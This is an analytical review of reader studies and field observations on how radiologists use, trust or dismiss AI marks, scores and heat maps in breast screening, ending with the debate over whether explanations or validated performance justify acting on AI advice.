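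Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, says that the eye-tracking data explain how the readers came to miss the cancers. This seems too strong. A 6% drop in the fixation rate is small compared with the loss of nearly half the cancers that the readers had found alone. Some readers may have looked at the cancer for long enough but dismissed it because the software had not flagged it.

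In a Swedish experiment, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) measured what happens when the software is wrong less often. They used mammograms from 758 women, half of whom developed cancer within two years. Three radiologists shared the double reading and discussion of the cases, first without AI and six weeks later with marks and scores from Lunit's software. The researchers set the threshold for a positive result at 40 to match the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening.

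| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

The radiologists moved towards the software's balance between missed cancers and false alarms. When they used it, they found 16 cancers they had previously missed but missed 39 they had previously found. They also recalled 71 fewer healthy women. Whether that is a good trade-off depends on how common cancer is, and the reduction in false alarms would matter much more in ordinary screening, where cancer is rarer.

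In the two reading positions combined, the radiologists withdrew 168 flags and added only six. They had already flagged most of the suspicious examinations in the first session, which probably left few chances to add more. The session with AI always came second, as in the British study.

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues also recorded which signs the radiologists had seen before they changed their minds. They state that readers were more likely to be misled into dropping a flag for subtle signs, such as asymmetries and architectural distortions, than for calcifications. Their table shows that readers dropped more flags for subtle signs, but not that they dropped more by mistake. Because of the software, the radiologists dropped 34 of 166 flags on examinations with an asymmetry, and they were usually right to do so, since 30 of those 34 women were healthy. They dropped only 17 of 215 flags on examinations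 with calcifications, but 12 of those 17 women had cancer.

Another eye-tracking experiment was more favourable to AI. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* reports that radiologists had a higher mean AUC when they read 150 mammograms with software that scored suspicious regions from 1 to 100. According to RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms*, the 12 radiologists spent more time looking at regions containing real lesions, but there was no evidence that their average sensitivity or specificity changed. This is compatible with the British result, because the software was wrong in almost half of Taib's cases by design, and a tool can improve decisions on average while making them worse whenever it fails.

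In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) rates the evidence that reliance on AI impairs performance as a signal from single or limited studies. That rating is fair for the size of the effect in mammography. The direction is better established, because readers given wrong suggestions or no mark made more mistakes in several experiments with different designs.

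Software that draws heat maps only over the areas it marks gives no explanation when it misses a cancer. A radiologist who sees no marks has no reason to ask for an explanation, even though she most needs one in these cases.

### Heat maps that a radiologist drew

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues tested whether an explanation protects radiologists from wrong suggestions. They gave reasons to expect either result. An explanation might let a radiologist trace a suggestion back to the image and spot the mistake. But a busy radiologist might use it only to justify what she already intended to do, or assume the system is sound just because it provides an explanation.

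Researchers recruited 92 radiologists, two thirds from Iran and the rest from Europe, who read 15 mammograms online and gave each breast a BI-RADS category from 1 to 5. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each of the 30 breasts. The researchers made eight of these suggestions wrong, six by one category and two by two categories. Half of the errors were too high and half too low.

The radiologists were divided at random among seven groups. Three groups tested explanations:

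| Group | What the radiologists could open |
|---|---|
| Control | The suggested category |
| Partial explanation | The category and a heat map |
| Full explanation | The category, a heat map and a chart of case attributes |

The other four groups all received the full explanation and were used to test attitudes toward medical AI. One group watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, another a video about its weaknesses, and a third a video about both. The fourth watched no video.

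The researchers told everyone that an AI system was helping them, but there was no such system. A senior radiologist drew the heat maps by hand, colouring the areas most likely to be abnormal. A senior radiologist also produced the chart, rating attributes such as the lesion's shape, margin and density, and the woman's age, from −3 (suggesting benign) to 3 (suggesting malignant).

The experiment therefore tests how radiologists respond to a display that looks like an explanation. It cannot test a saliency method, because there was no model whose workings the maps could reflect. An expert placed the maps, so they were probably more accurate than real ones, which often miss the cancer. They were less useful for detecting classification errors. If the system suggests category 4 for a mass that belongs in category 3, a map showing where the mass lies does not help the radiologist notice the error.

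The radiologists chose the correct category for 78% of the breasts with a correct suggestion and 28% of those with a wrong one. When a suggestion was wrong, they usually erred in the same direction, and the two largest errors in the suggestions produced the two largest average errors by the radiologists. One suggestion that was too high had no visible effect. Overall, the radiologists were right 64% of the time, compared with 73% for the invented system.

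The three explanation groups did not differ significantly in their errors. The four attitude groups did not either, so a video warning about the weaknesses of AI did not measurably reduce errors. Similarly, Sánchez describes a trial in which bad advice from a model still misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

The results section does not give the error rate for each explanation group or the uncertainty around the differences, so the explanations may have helped modestly. They cannot have eliminated the errors, because accuracy across the whole experiment was only 28% when the suggestion was wrong, even though six of the seven groups had access to a heat map.

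### How the radiologists used the explanations

The researchers hid the suggestion and the explanations behind buttons or icons, which let them record what each radiologist consulted and in what order. When a heat map was available, the radiologists opened it for 83% of the mammograms, though it stayed open for only 13% of the reading time. In about half of all readings, they looked at the map before the suggestion. They may have used the map more to find out where to look than to check the suggestion.

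The radiologists hardly used the chart, keeping it open for more than two seconds in only 9% of the cases where they could have. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether the attributes it showed, such as margin and shape, help. The result is still informative about design, because the radiologists preferred the heat map even though the chart was closer to their own vocabulary and gave the kind of reason that the senior radiologists in Ketabi's survey had asked for.

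Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues then traced the steps that led to each kind of decision. In 54% of the cases where a radiologist chose a category that was too low, the radiologist had opened a suggestion that was also too low. In about a quarter, the suggestion was right but the radiologist chose a lower category. In another 18%, the radiologist never opened the suggestion.

The pattern was different when radiologists chose a category that was too high. In 46% of these errors, the system's suggestion was correct and the radiologist chose a higher category, usually for a breast with only a benign finding. Only a third came from following a suggestion that was too high. When radiologists disagreed with the system, they were wrong 70% of the time.

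A useful explanation would therefore have to make radiologists doubt bad advice and also lead them to accept good advice that they would otherwise overrule. A map that made them more sceptical of all advice would help them catch bad advice, but they would also overrule more good advice.

The setting limits how far these results apply to a screening clinic. The radiologists used their own screens, which may have hidden fine calcifications. More than half of them read fewer than ten mammograms a week, and 71% had never used CAD or AI. No group worked entirely without suggestions.

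### Real heat maps beside altered advice

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a newer experiment that got a different result with heat maps from a real model. Filippo Pesapane led it at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart, first alone, then with an AI recommendation similar to a BI-RADS category, and finally with the recommendation and a Grad-CAM heat map. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category.

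The researchers measured two kinds of error. For some mammograms, radiologists saw the recommendation before deciding, and the researchers counted how often they followed an altered one. For others, radiologists saw the recommendation after their first reading, and the researchers counted how often they abandoned a correct reading to follow an altered recommendation.

| | Recommendation alone | Recommendation with heat map |
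|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong recommendation shown first | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Changed a correct reading to match a wrong recommendation | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The map halved both kinds of error. The two least experienced radiologists improved most, and their rate of the first kind of error fell from 41.7% to 20.0%. The two most experienced radiologists still made errors on about one in six altered cases.

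These are the most encouraging results so far for heat maps in mammography, but some of the improvement may come from practice. The radiologists always used the maps in the last reading, after they had seen every mammogram twice and worked with the AI once. A fairer design would have given half the radiologists the maps in the second reading and the other half in the third.

The second problem is how the researchers created the errors. They altered the recommendation but, judging by the description, left the model's heat map unchanged. A radiologist might then see a red patch beside a low category and suspect that something was wrong. When a real detector makes a mistake, the same faulty computation produces both the score and the map, so the two are more likely to agree. The experiment may show that radiologists can notice a mismatch between two outputs, a useful skill that would help less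 against natural errors.

The size of the effect is also somewhat uncertain. The adjusted odds of following a wrong recommendation were 0.56 times as high with the map as without it, while the raw counts in the table imply a ratio of about 0.38. Both figures indicate a benefit, and adjustment can change such a ratio, but the news report does not explain the difference.

The Milan result may be compatible with the earlier null result, because Rezazade Mehrizi's experiment could have missed a benefit as large as the one in Milan. If its seven groups were about equal in size, each contained 13 radiologists, who made about 390 decisions in total. Suppose the heat map had improved their accuracy by 18 percentage points on the wrong suggestions, the size of the Milan effect, and made no difference to the rest. Only 27% of the suggestions were wrong, so overall accuracy would have risen by about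 5 points. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of 7 points between two groups of that size.

Neither experiment shows whether maps improve decisions when the advice is sound. On the unaltered cases in Milan, accuracy rose from 86.2% when the radiologists read alone to 90.1% when they had both the recommendation and the map, but the recommendation alone could have produced some or all of the gain.

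### Judging the advice by its map

Even a radiologist who examines a heat map carefully may draw the wrong conclusion from it. The clearest examples come from an ultrasound reader study of IBUS, which combines images with radiologists' BI-RADS descriptors. Zhong and colleagues asked eight radiologists to assess 300 cases alone, then again at least two weeks later with the system's estimated chance of cancer, the three most likely BI-RADS grades and a heat map.

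With the estimate and the map, the radiologists' average sensitivity rose from 67.9% to 74.0%, while their specificity barely changed, from 83.0% to 83.6%. They also agreed with one another more often. No radiologist saw the estimate without the map, so the study cannot show how much of the gain, if any, came from the explanation.

The radiologists also rated how well each map covered the region on which they based their own diagnosis. Zhong and colleagues report that grades changed only in cases where the radiologist considered the map clinically relevant, and take this as a sign that readers used the maps to decide when to trust the system. However, their supplement includes an exception. For one cancer that the system had recognised, all eight radiologists thought the map highlighted the wrong region, yet all four junior readers switched from benign to malignant, and three of them raised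 the grade.

The supplement also presents four cases in which most readers kept their original diagnosis.

| The system's answer | Biopsy result | Readers who thought the map highlighted the wrong region | What most readers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant | Malignant | 7 of 8 | 7 kept "benign" and were wrong |
| Malignant | Benign | 6 of 8 | 6 kept "benign" and were right |
| Benign | Malignant | None | 6 kept "malignant" and were right |
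| Benign | Benign | None | 5 kept "malignant" and were wrong |

In the first case, seven radiologists missed a cancer that the system had detected, perhaps partly because they distrusted its map. In the second, distrusting the map helped them, because the system was wrong. In the last two, everyone found the map reasonable, but the system was wrong in one case and right in the other. If the radiologists had accepted the system's answer only when its map looked reasonable, they would have been right about half the time.

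These four hand-picked cases illustrate how a radiologist who judges the advice by the plausibility of its map can be misled, though they cannot establish how often this happens. She may doubt a correct answer because its map faithfully highlights tissue she would ignore, or trust a wrong answer because its map falls on the lesion.

The value of being shown where to look may also depend on how much the reader already knows. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes an experiment by Susanne Gaube and colleagues in which internal medicine and emergency physicians read chest X-rays significantly better after receiving annotated AI advice, while radiologists improved only slightly. A specialist has probably already looked at the place the annotation marks. The faint asymmetry may be an exception, because the radiologist had looked at it and seen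 no reason to recall the patient.

### Percentages as explanations

According to an RSNA press release, Dratsch suggested that showing readers the probability of each output could reduce automation bias, as could teaching them how the system produces its outputs and making them feel accountable for their own decisions.

An experiment with radiology residents gives some reason to doubt that a percentage is enough. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, used ChatGPT to write 15 fictional breast imaging reports. Each came with an estimated risk of malignancy and a short interpretation. The estimate suited the case in one version and was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points in the other. Twenty residents each read all 15 cases, some with the right estimate and some with the wrong one.

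| Residents | Right management, correct estimate | Right management, wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The drop was largest for cancers. Residents early in training recommended the right management for 92% of malignant cases when the estimate was correct, and for 48% when it was too low. The advanced residents were hardly affected. Asked to rate their confidence in the estimates from 1 to 5, they gave the correct ones a median of 5 and the wrong ones a median of 1. The less experienced residents gave medians of 4 and 3, which suggests that they partly noticed the problem but often followed the estimate anyway.

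Experience gave far more protection here than in Dratsch's experiment, where even the most experienced radiologists were right less than half the time after a wrong suggestion. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. The residents read a written report that already described the findings, and it is easy to reject an estimate of 10% beside a description of a spiculated mass. The radiologists in Dratsch's study had to find and interpret any mass themselves.

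Another limit of the study is that two radiologists decided the correct answers by consensus, because the fictional patients had no biopsies. Every case included both a percentage and an interpretation, so the experiment cannot separate their effects or show how the residents would have done without either. The residents received only a verdict in words and numbers, without a reason they could check against an image.

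### Speed and confidence

A heat map takes time to read, but it could save time by showing the radiologist where to look. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found no significant difference in reading time among their groups, which averaged about 1.3 minutes per mammogram. Radiologists who spent longer than average on a case were more often correct.

The effect of marks and scores on reading time varies between experiments. In the Swedish study, the average time for a double reading fell from 21 seconds to 13. RSNA reports no evidence of a change in the eye-tracking study with 12 radiologists. In Taib's study, the median time rose with the number of marks, from 25 seconds with none to 34 seconds with four or more, though mammograms with more marks may be harder to read. Faster reading is also hard to interpret on its own, because a radiologist may finish sooner by searching less thoroughly.

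The mammography experiments provide the least evidence on how explanations affect radiologists' confidence. Dratsch and colleagues asked radiologists how confident they were in their own ratings, but gave them no explanations. The comparison between the Milan readings was based on the categories the radiologists chose, and the residents in the ChatGPT study rated their confidence in the software rather than in themselves. Pesapane warns in his column that a saliency map can make a wrong assessment feel more convincing. In his own experiment, radiologists followed wrong advice less often with a map, but those who did follow it might still have felt surer than before.

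Testing this would require a third group of readers. One group would receive a detector's marks and scores, a second would also receive its heat maps, and a third would receive equally vivid maps from a copy of the network with scrambled weights. If the second and third groups became equally confident, the colours would be responsible for that confidence, not the information in them. The test should use errors the detector actually made, so that each wrong score comes with the map that the same computation produced.

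## How radiologists deal with unexplained marks at work

Radiologists in the experiments often followed wrong advice. Two studies of ordinary work, one in an American hospital and one in a Swedish screening programme, found that breast radiologists usually disregarded marks that only the software had made. Chest radiologists in the American hospital examined such marks closely and often changed their minds.

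### Ten months in an American hospital

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied a large teaching hospital they call Urbanside. Starting in January 2019, they spent more than 500 hours over ten months watching 40 radiologists in three departments, and documented over 1,000 cases. They also held 33 interviews. The radiologists were often teaching students and residents, so they explained much of their reasoning aloud.

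The breast department looked for cancer on mammograms. The chest department looked for lung cancer on CT scans, which show the body in thin slices. The third department estimated children's bone age, which helps doctors decide whether a child needs growth hormone. Each department had a tool that used neural networks and had performed about as well as radiologists in published tests. The tools gave no reasons for their results, and the radiologists opened the results only after forming their own opinion. In all three departments, the software and the radiologist disagreed in most of the cases the researchers observed.

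| Department | Images | What the tool displayed | Usual response to a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | Flat and three-dimensional mammograms, sometimes ultrasound | A star for a mass, a triangle for calcifications, a plus sign for both | A quick look, then dismissal |
| Chest | CT scans in slices of 5 mm and 1 mm | A circle around each suspected nodule (a small, round spot) | A close examination, often followed by a change of opinion |
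| Bone age | One X-ray of the hand | An age in years and months | Another look at the same X-ray, with little change of opinion |

The breast radiologists each evaluated over 100 patients on a typical day and spent less than three minutes on an average case. Most of their disagreements with the tool were about extra places it had marked. One radiologist could not see why it had marked some calcifications but not others that looked identical to her. Another saw no difference between the marked tissue and normal tissue nearby. The tool also marked old scars, and masses the radiologists already knew about from earlier images. They usually glanced at such marks and moved on, which one of them called "blowing it off".

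The radiologists gave no more weight to a missing mark. One explained that she couldn't cancel a biopsy of an area that worried her just because the tool hadn't marked it. In the British experiment, by contrast, readers seemed to dismiss real cancers that the software hadn't marked.

Ignoring the tool may sometimes have led to unnecessary tests. In one case, a radiologist asked for more images of an area that the tool had not marked, and a colleague who read the new images a week later judged the area benign. Lebovitz and colleagues saw this pattern several times, but they did not have the long-term records to check whether the tool was right.

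### Interrogating a mark

The chest radiologists were just as puzzled by their tool, but they investigated what it marked. They would zoom in on the circled spot, scroll through the neighbouring slices, change the contrast and compare earlier scans. Scrolling helps because a white dot that continues from slice to slice is probably a blood vessel, while one that stops abruptly may be a nodule. Lebovitz and colleagues call such habits *AI interrogation practices*, meaning whatever experts do to relate an AI's claim to their own.

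One radiologist found three circles on spots he had not flagged. He examined each, rejected one and added the other two to his findings. Another checked two unexpected circles and decided they marked normal bits of bone that can resemble nodules. When the results failed to load for one scan, a third radiologist messaged and then phoned the technician. She was reluctant to write her report without the results.

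None of these checks showed how the software worked. The radiologist who found bone under the circles could only guess that the software had marked it because it looked like a nodule. That guess was plausible, but he could not test whether it was faithful to what the software had computed. He could still overrule the mark because he had established that the tissue was bone.

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that three factors may determine whether professionals develop these practices: whether the tool reduces their uncertainty, how much time pressure they face, and how much other evidence they can consult.

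The third factor fits the bone-age department well. When the tool gave an age close to 10 for a boy the radiologist had judged to be between 8 and 9, she could only look again at the same X-ray and textbook. The textbook has one standard image for each year of age, so she also could not make sense of an answer in years and months. The researchers learned from published papers that the tool's algorithm could produce saliency maps of the hand, but Urbanside had not installed that feature.

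Lack of evidence is a weaker explanation for the breast department, because the radiologists there had several views, earlier mammograms and sometimes ultrasound. But they had very little time, and after years of unhelpful marks they expected little from new ones.

Radiologists in the two cancer departments also found different parts of their work difficult. Chest radiologists were most afraid of missing a nodule among hundreds of similar white dots. Once they had found one, they could use fairly explicit rules about size and growth to judge how worrying it was. Breast radiologists also worried about missing abnormalities, but they found it harder to decide whether an abnormality was malignant. A mark without an explanation helps radiologists find a lesion but does little to help them judge it. On this reading, the breast radiologists needed a reason to think that the marked tissue was cancer,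 and the tool didn't give them one.

The study can't show which of these causes mattered most, because the departments differed in their tasks, images, tools and workloads. Attitudes are an unlikely cause, since the researchers found no significant difference between the departments' views of AI. Senior and junior radiologists also used the tools in similar ways.

Interrogating the marks takes time. Radiologists ask a colleague for an opinion only when they are particularly unsure, but the software gave one on every case, including easy ones. One chest radiologist said the help was worth the extra time. Lebovitz and colleagues do not report how much time it took, but for a breast radiologist with 100 patients a day, an extra 30 seconds each would add 50 minutes. The radiologists who dismissed the marks also lost some time, since they still had to open and glance at them.

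The breast tool was an older type than those now on sale. Urbanside had bought it several years before 2019, though the vendor had updated it many times since. Many American breast centres bought such tools after the government required insurers in 2003 to pay for their use. The tool's marks had no scores, so a radiologist could not tell a borderline mark from one that the software rated highly. Current products give scores, and some use earlier images, which might prevent marks on masses that have been there for years. It may have been sensible to ignore most of the Urbanside tool's marks, but ignoring most marks from a newer system could be a mistake.

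### Who was recalled in Stockholm

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes ScreenTrustCAD, a trial of a newer system at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm. The system was INSIGHT MMG, made by Lunit, which helped fund the trial. From April 2021 to June 2022, two radiologists and INSIGHT MMG each read every examination without seeing one another's results. If any of the three flagged it as abnormal, two radiologists held a *consensus discussion* and decided whether to recall the woman.

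During the discussion, the radiologists could see the software's score for the examination, along with an outline and score for each finding. They had attended a workshop on what the scores and outlines meant. The software flagged examinations that scored at least 53.4, far above Lunit's recommended threshold of 10. The researchers had chosen 53.4 beforehand using older mammograms from the same make of X-ray machine.

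*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) reports what happened to 5,489 flagged examinations among 54,991 women. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's counts.

| Who flagged the examination | Flagged | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 100 recalled | Cancers per 100 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22 | 1.0 |
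| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25 | 9.7 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34 | 28.3 |

(The recalls add up to 1,353, five more than the total of 1,348 that Dembrower and colleagues give.)

A flag from one radiologist was three times as likely to lead to a recall as a flag from the AI alone, but women recalled after an AI flag were about six times as likely to have cancer as those recalled after a radiologist's flag. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports that 13% of the women in the AI group had invasive cancer, compared with 3.07% in the radiologist group, so the difference doesn't come only from early cancers that had not yet spread.

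When one radiologist had flagged an examination and the second radiologist agreed, the panel recalled 57% of the women. When the AI agreed instead, the panel recalled only 39%, although 61 cancers were found in this group and nine in the other. The panels seem to have given more weight to a colleague's agreement than to the AI's, even though the AI's agreement was the better sign of cancer.

### Distrust and other explanations

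AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the researchers took these results to mean that radiologists rely on AI and on colleagues to different degrees. This would fit what Lebovitz and colleagues saw at Urbanside. A radiologist can often guess what a colleague saw in a flagged spot, because they learned to read the same signs, but she may have no idea what the software responded to when it flagged one.

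But the researchers also acknowledge that the AI may flag cancers whose signs are less obvious to radiologists. This is likely, because two radiologists had already judged every AI-only examination normal, while only one had done so for each examination flagged by a single radiologist. The panels came from the same 11 radiologists at the hospital, so they would often have seen as little in the AI-only examinations as the first two readers had. Even a panel that trusted the AI as much as a colleague might have recalled fewer of the women flagged only by the AI.

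The panels may also have recognised many of the AI's marks as harmless. In a tomosynthesis study by Shahrvini and colleagues, described in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), AI and radiologists had the same rate of false-positive examinations (10%), but the AI produced nearly three times as many individual false findings, often benign calcifications. The Stockholm panels could have dismissed such findings for good reason, especially if the findings had not changed since earlier mammograms.

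The high cancer rate among the 86 women doesn't prove that the panels should have recalled many more. The panels chose 86 examinations out of 1,886, presumably the most convincing ones, and strict selection tends to produce a high cancer rate. Recalling the other 1,800 would be as productive as the recalls prompted by a single radiologist only if they included about 62 cancers. No one yet knows how many they include. Some of the missed cancers will appear between screening rounds, and the researchers plan to count them once enough time has passed.

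The evidence is firmer for the women whom radiologists flagged and the AI did not. The panels recalled 623 of these women and found 18 cancers, or about one for every 35 recalls. The panels may have trusted their colleagues too much, as well as the software too little.

Dismissing an AI mark can mean missing a cancer. AuntMinnie shows mammograms from two women whom the panels recalled although neither of the first two readers had flagged them. One, aged 55 with a score of 73, had a 9 mm invasive cancer that had already reached a lymph node. The other, aged 49 with a score of 54, just above the threshold, had a 6 mm invasive cancer.

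Researchers could separate the effect of distrust from that of faint signs by showing panels the same outlines on the same mammograms, attributed sometimes to a colleague and sometimes to AI. If the panels recalled fewer women when they believed the outline came from AI, the difference would be due to the outline's source. Until someone runs such a test, it is reasonable to think that the Stockholm radiologists discounted the software somewhat, but the 4.6% and 14.2% do not measure how much.

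### Arbitration when one reader cannot answer

When AI replaces the second reader, the arbitrators have to settle disagreements between a person and a program. The human reader gives them a location and a rating, and the software gives them an outline and a score. They can ask only the human reader to explain the concern, so for the software's marks they have to examine the tissue and decide whether they would have flagged it themselves.

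The contrast with human double reading is smaller than it sounds, because the radiologists in the Stockholm consensus discussion were not necessarily the ones who had first read the examination. They too might have had only a colleague's written reading to work from.

Arbitrators therefore depend heavily on the software marking the right place. In the British test, Lunit's software placed its marks at least as well as human readers did. Taib and colleagues counted how many of the 328 cancers each reader both located and scored highly enough for recall. The software's count was 287 at Lunit's recommended threshold and 298 at a threshold that matched human specificity, compared with 273 for the average human reader.

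Human readers often miss the same cancers as the software. The software left 13 cancers unmarked, including two of the test's 19 asymmetries, and typically about 63% of the human readers missed these cancers too. An arbitrator therefore can't assume that the human reader caught whatever the software missed.

In five breasts, the software's score was high enough for recall, but it got at least one cancer wrong in each. It left four of the eight cancers in these breasts unmarked and scored another too low. One breast contained an 8 mm mass that the software did not mark. It gave its highest score for that breast, 47, to a spot above the mass and further out. Only 238 of 648 human readers found the mass.

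Suppose such a case went to arbitration after the human reader had also overlooked the mass. The arbitrators would see normal tissue at the marked spot and have good reason to reject the mark, and they might then send home a woman with cancer in that breast. (Taib and colleagues note that the spot itself could also have been a cancer that nobody had biopsied.) An arbitrator would do better to search the whole breast again than to inspect only the marked spot.

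The human reader and the software may both recommend recall but mark different places. If a programme sends only disagreements about recall to arbitration, nobody may notice that the marks differ. The clinic that examines the woman next would then need both sets of marks.

Arbitrators also have to deal with false alarms. At its recommended threshold, the software wrongly flagged 111 of the 882 breasts without cancer in the British test, while the average human reader wrongly flagged 184. In ordinary screening, most of the software's flags may be false alarms. In Stockholm, only about one in 100 examinations flagged by the AI alone led to a cancer diagnosis.

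Arbitration can still work reasonably well. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, used past mammograms from 50,000 women at two British centres and asked 22 readers to arbitrate 8,732 cases in their usual way. After arbitration, one human reader plus AI was no worse than two human readers in sensitivity or specificity, within a margin of 5%. The arbitrators improved specificity by overruling the AI when it had wrongly recommended recall.

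Some programmes keep both human readers and add the software as an extra check. In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, human readers re-examined cases the AI had flagged, which added 4% to 6% to the total reading workload. Of the cancers found this way, 83% were invasive and 47% measured 10 mm or less. This is a modest amount of extra work, and it gives the software's marks the proper examination that the breast radiologists at Urbanside felt they had no time for.

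### Checking the faint asymmetry

The radiologist looking at the faint asymmetry can test the software's mark much as the chest radiologists did. She can make five checks, none of which requires an explanation from the software.

| Check | Reassuring result | Worrying result |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier mammograms | The same patch, unchanged for years | A new or more conspicuous patch |
| The CC view | No counterpart at the matching depth | A faint counterpart |
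| Magnification | Ordinary strands crossing | A ragged edge, distortion or fine calcifications |
| Ultrasound | Normal tissue or a simple cyst | A solid, irregular mass |
| A colleague | Sees nothing unusual without being told where to look | Picks out the same patch |

The radiologist should probably start with the earlier mammograms, because they take only seconds to open and the software may not have used them. She can also check the CC view, which is already on her screen. If she asks a colleague, he should read the images before she mentions the mark, since knowing about it could influence him. Diagnostic Imaging reports research in which double reading with arbitration found more cancers than single reading and led to fewer recalls. The invasive cancers that only the second reader found were also smaller, averaging 14.2 mm compared with 16.7 mm.

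Zooming in on the existing image only enlarges its pixels. For a true magnification view or an ultrasound, the radiologist would normally have to recall the patient. Most recalls don't lead to a biopsy. In the whole ScreenTrustCAD trial, the panels recalled 1,716 women and 414 had a biopsy, but the other 1,302 still had to come back and wait for an answer.

Each reassuring result can be wrong. An asymmetry that looks unchanged can still be cancer, as in the case GMIC's developers reported, and some cancers appear in only one view. A colleague's agreement is also limited reassurance, because two radiologists had already cleared the mammograms of the 19 women in Stockholm whose cancers only the AI flagged.

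A radiologist can also be right to dismiss the mark. AuntMinnie's *AI interpretation leads to high NPV, recall rates in breast imaging* shows a mammogram on which AI circled an asymmetry in the outer left breast, on the CC view, and rated the examination intermediate risk. The radiologist read it as negative, and the woman was not diagnosed with cancer within a year.

All five checks are about the breast, so none of them would tell the radiologist what had raised the score to 85. Often she would not need to know. If the patch were new, she would recall the woman whatever the software had responded to. The decision would be hardest if there were no earlier mammogram, the CC view showed nothing and her colleague saw nothing. The score would then be her only reason for a recall, and panels in Stockholm recalled about one in 22 of the women whom only the AI had flagged.

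## Whether a radiologist needs an explanation or proof of performance

Some philosophers and doctors think that a score of 85 alone can be enough reason to recall a woman if the software has done well in strict tests. Others think that a radiologist also needs reasons she can examine and pass on to the patient. When this debate began, neither side could cite a large trial of AI in breast screening, but such evidence now exists.

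### The case for trusting a tested system

London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, discusses what the computer scientist William Swartout wanted from expert systems, the hand-written advice programs that preceded machine learning. He wanted them to justify their advice by the principles of their field, including what causes what. A mammography system that did this might explain that lines radiate from a mass because a tumour is pulling on the surrounding tissue.

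London, a philosopher, replies that medicine often can't meet this demand either. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they were justified because they had good evidence that it worked. He argues that when knowledge of causes is patchy, verifying a method's results can matter more than explaining them. He adds in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals routinely overestimate their own skill at diagnosis and prediction and undervalue statistical methods. If he is right, a radiologist's feeling that an explanation makes sense is a poor way to check whether a score is correct.

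The comparison with aspirin has a weakness. A tablet has the same chemistry in every hospital, but a detector's scores can shift with the X-ray machine and the software version, so proof of its performance goes out of date faster. This doesn't refute London, because a hospital can repeat the tests, but it means his condition takes more work to meet.

In 2021 Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma reached a similar conclusion from *reliabilism*, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. On this view, the radiologist may believe a score without being able to follow the computation, as long as there is good evidence that the software is reliable, such as validation studies and a record of successful use. But Durán and Jongsma held that a justified belief does not by itself justify acting. Even if the radiologist is justified in believing that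 a woman has an 8% chance of cancer, whether to recall her also depends on what a recall would put her through.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam made a narrower argument the same year. They doubted that current explanation methods could give trustworthy reasons for a decision about an individual patient, and recommended rigorous testing instead. Tests of mammography heat maps mostly support their view. Unlike London's argument, theirs would weaken if explanation methods improved. Filippo Pesapane, who led the Milan heat-map experiment, and Francesco Sardanelli took a similarly practical position in 2025, accepting opacity if testing is strict.

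### The case for reasons

Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, argue that doctors benefit from being able to assess the reasons behind a recommendation before deciding whether to change their own judgement. In their example, a doctor prefers treatment X, and a transparent model recommends treatment Y, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She investigates, finds a link to a genetic disposition she had overlooked, and changes her mind. She could have reached the same decision by following an opaque model's recommendation, but she would have learned nothing to use with her next patient.

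A doctor who prefers treatment X faces a dilemma when an opaque model that is more accurate than doctors recommends Y. If she sticks to X, she is probably choosing the worse option for the patient. If she switches to Y, she abandons her own judgement without knowing what was wrong with it, which Lim and colleagues see as a threat to her integrity. She also cannot fully account for her decision, because she can only say that an accurate model recommended it. Accountability can also be a practical requirement. At the time of the trial run described in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Britain's national screening software required a reason for every recall, and Google's AI did not provide one.

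The dilemma is milder in screening, because the radiologist isn't choosing between treatments. She can recall the woman for more images, which will often show whether she or the model was right. The model's reasons could still help her decide when to recall someone. Suppose a model is right in 950 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases and a doctor in 900. They might both be right in 870 cases and both wrong in 20. In the remaining 110 they disagree, and the model is right in 80 and the doctor in 30.

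A doctor who always deferred to the model would be right 950 times. If explanations helped her recognise 15 of the 30 cases in which the model was wrong, she would be right 965 times. But if she also rejected 20 of the model's 80 correct answers because their explanations looked odd, she would be right only 945 times, and would have done better without the explanations. Experiments with radiologists have not settled which outcome is more likely.

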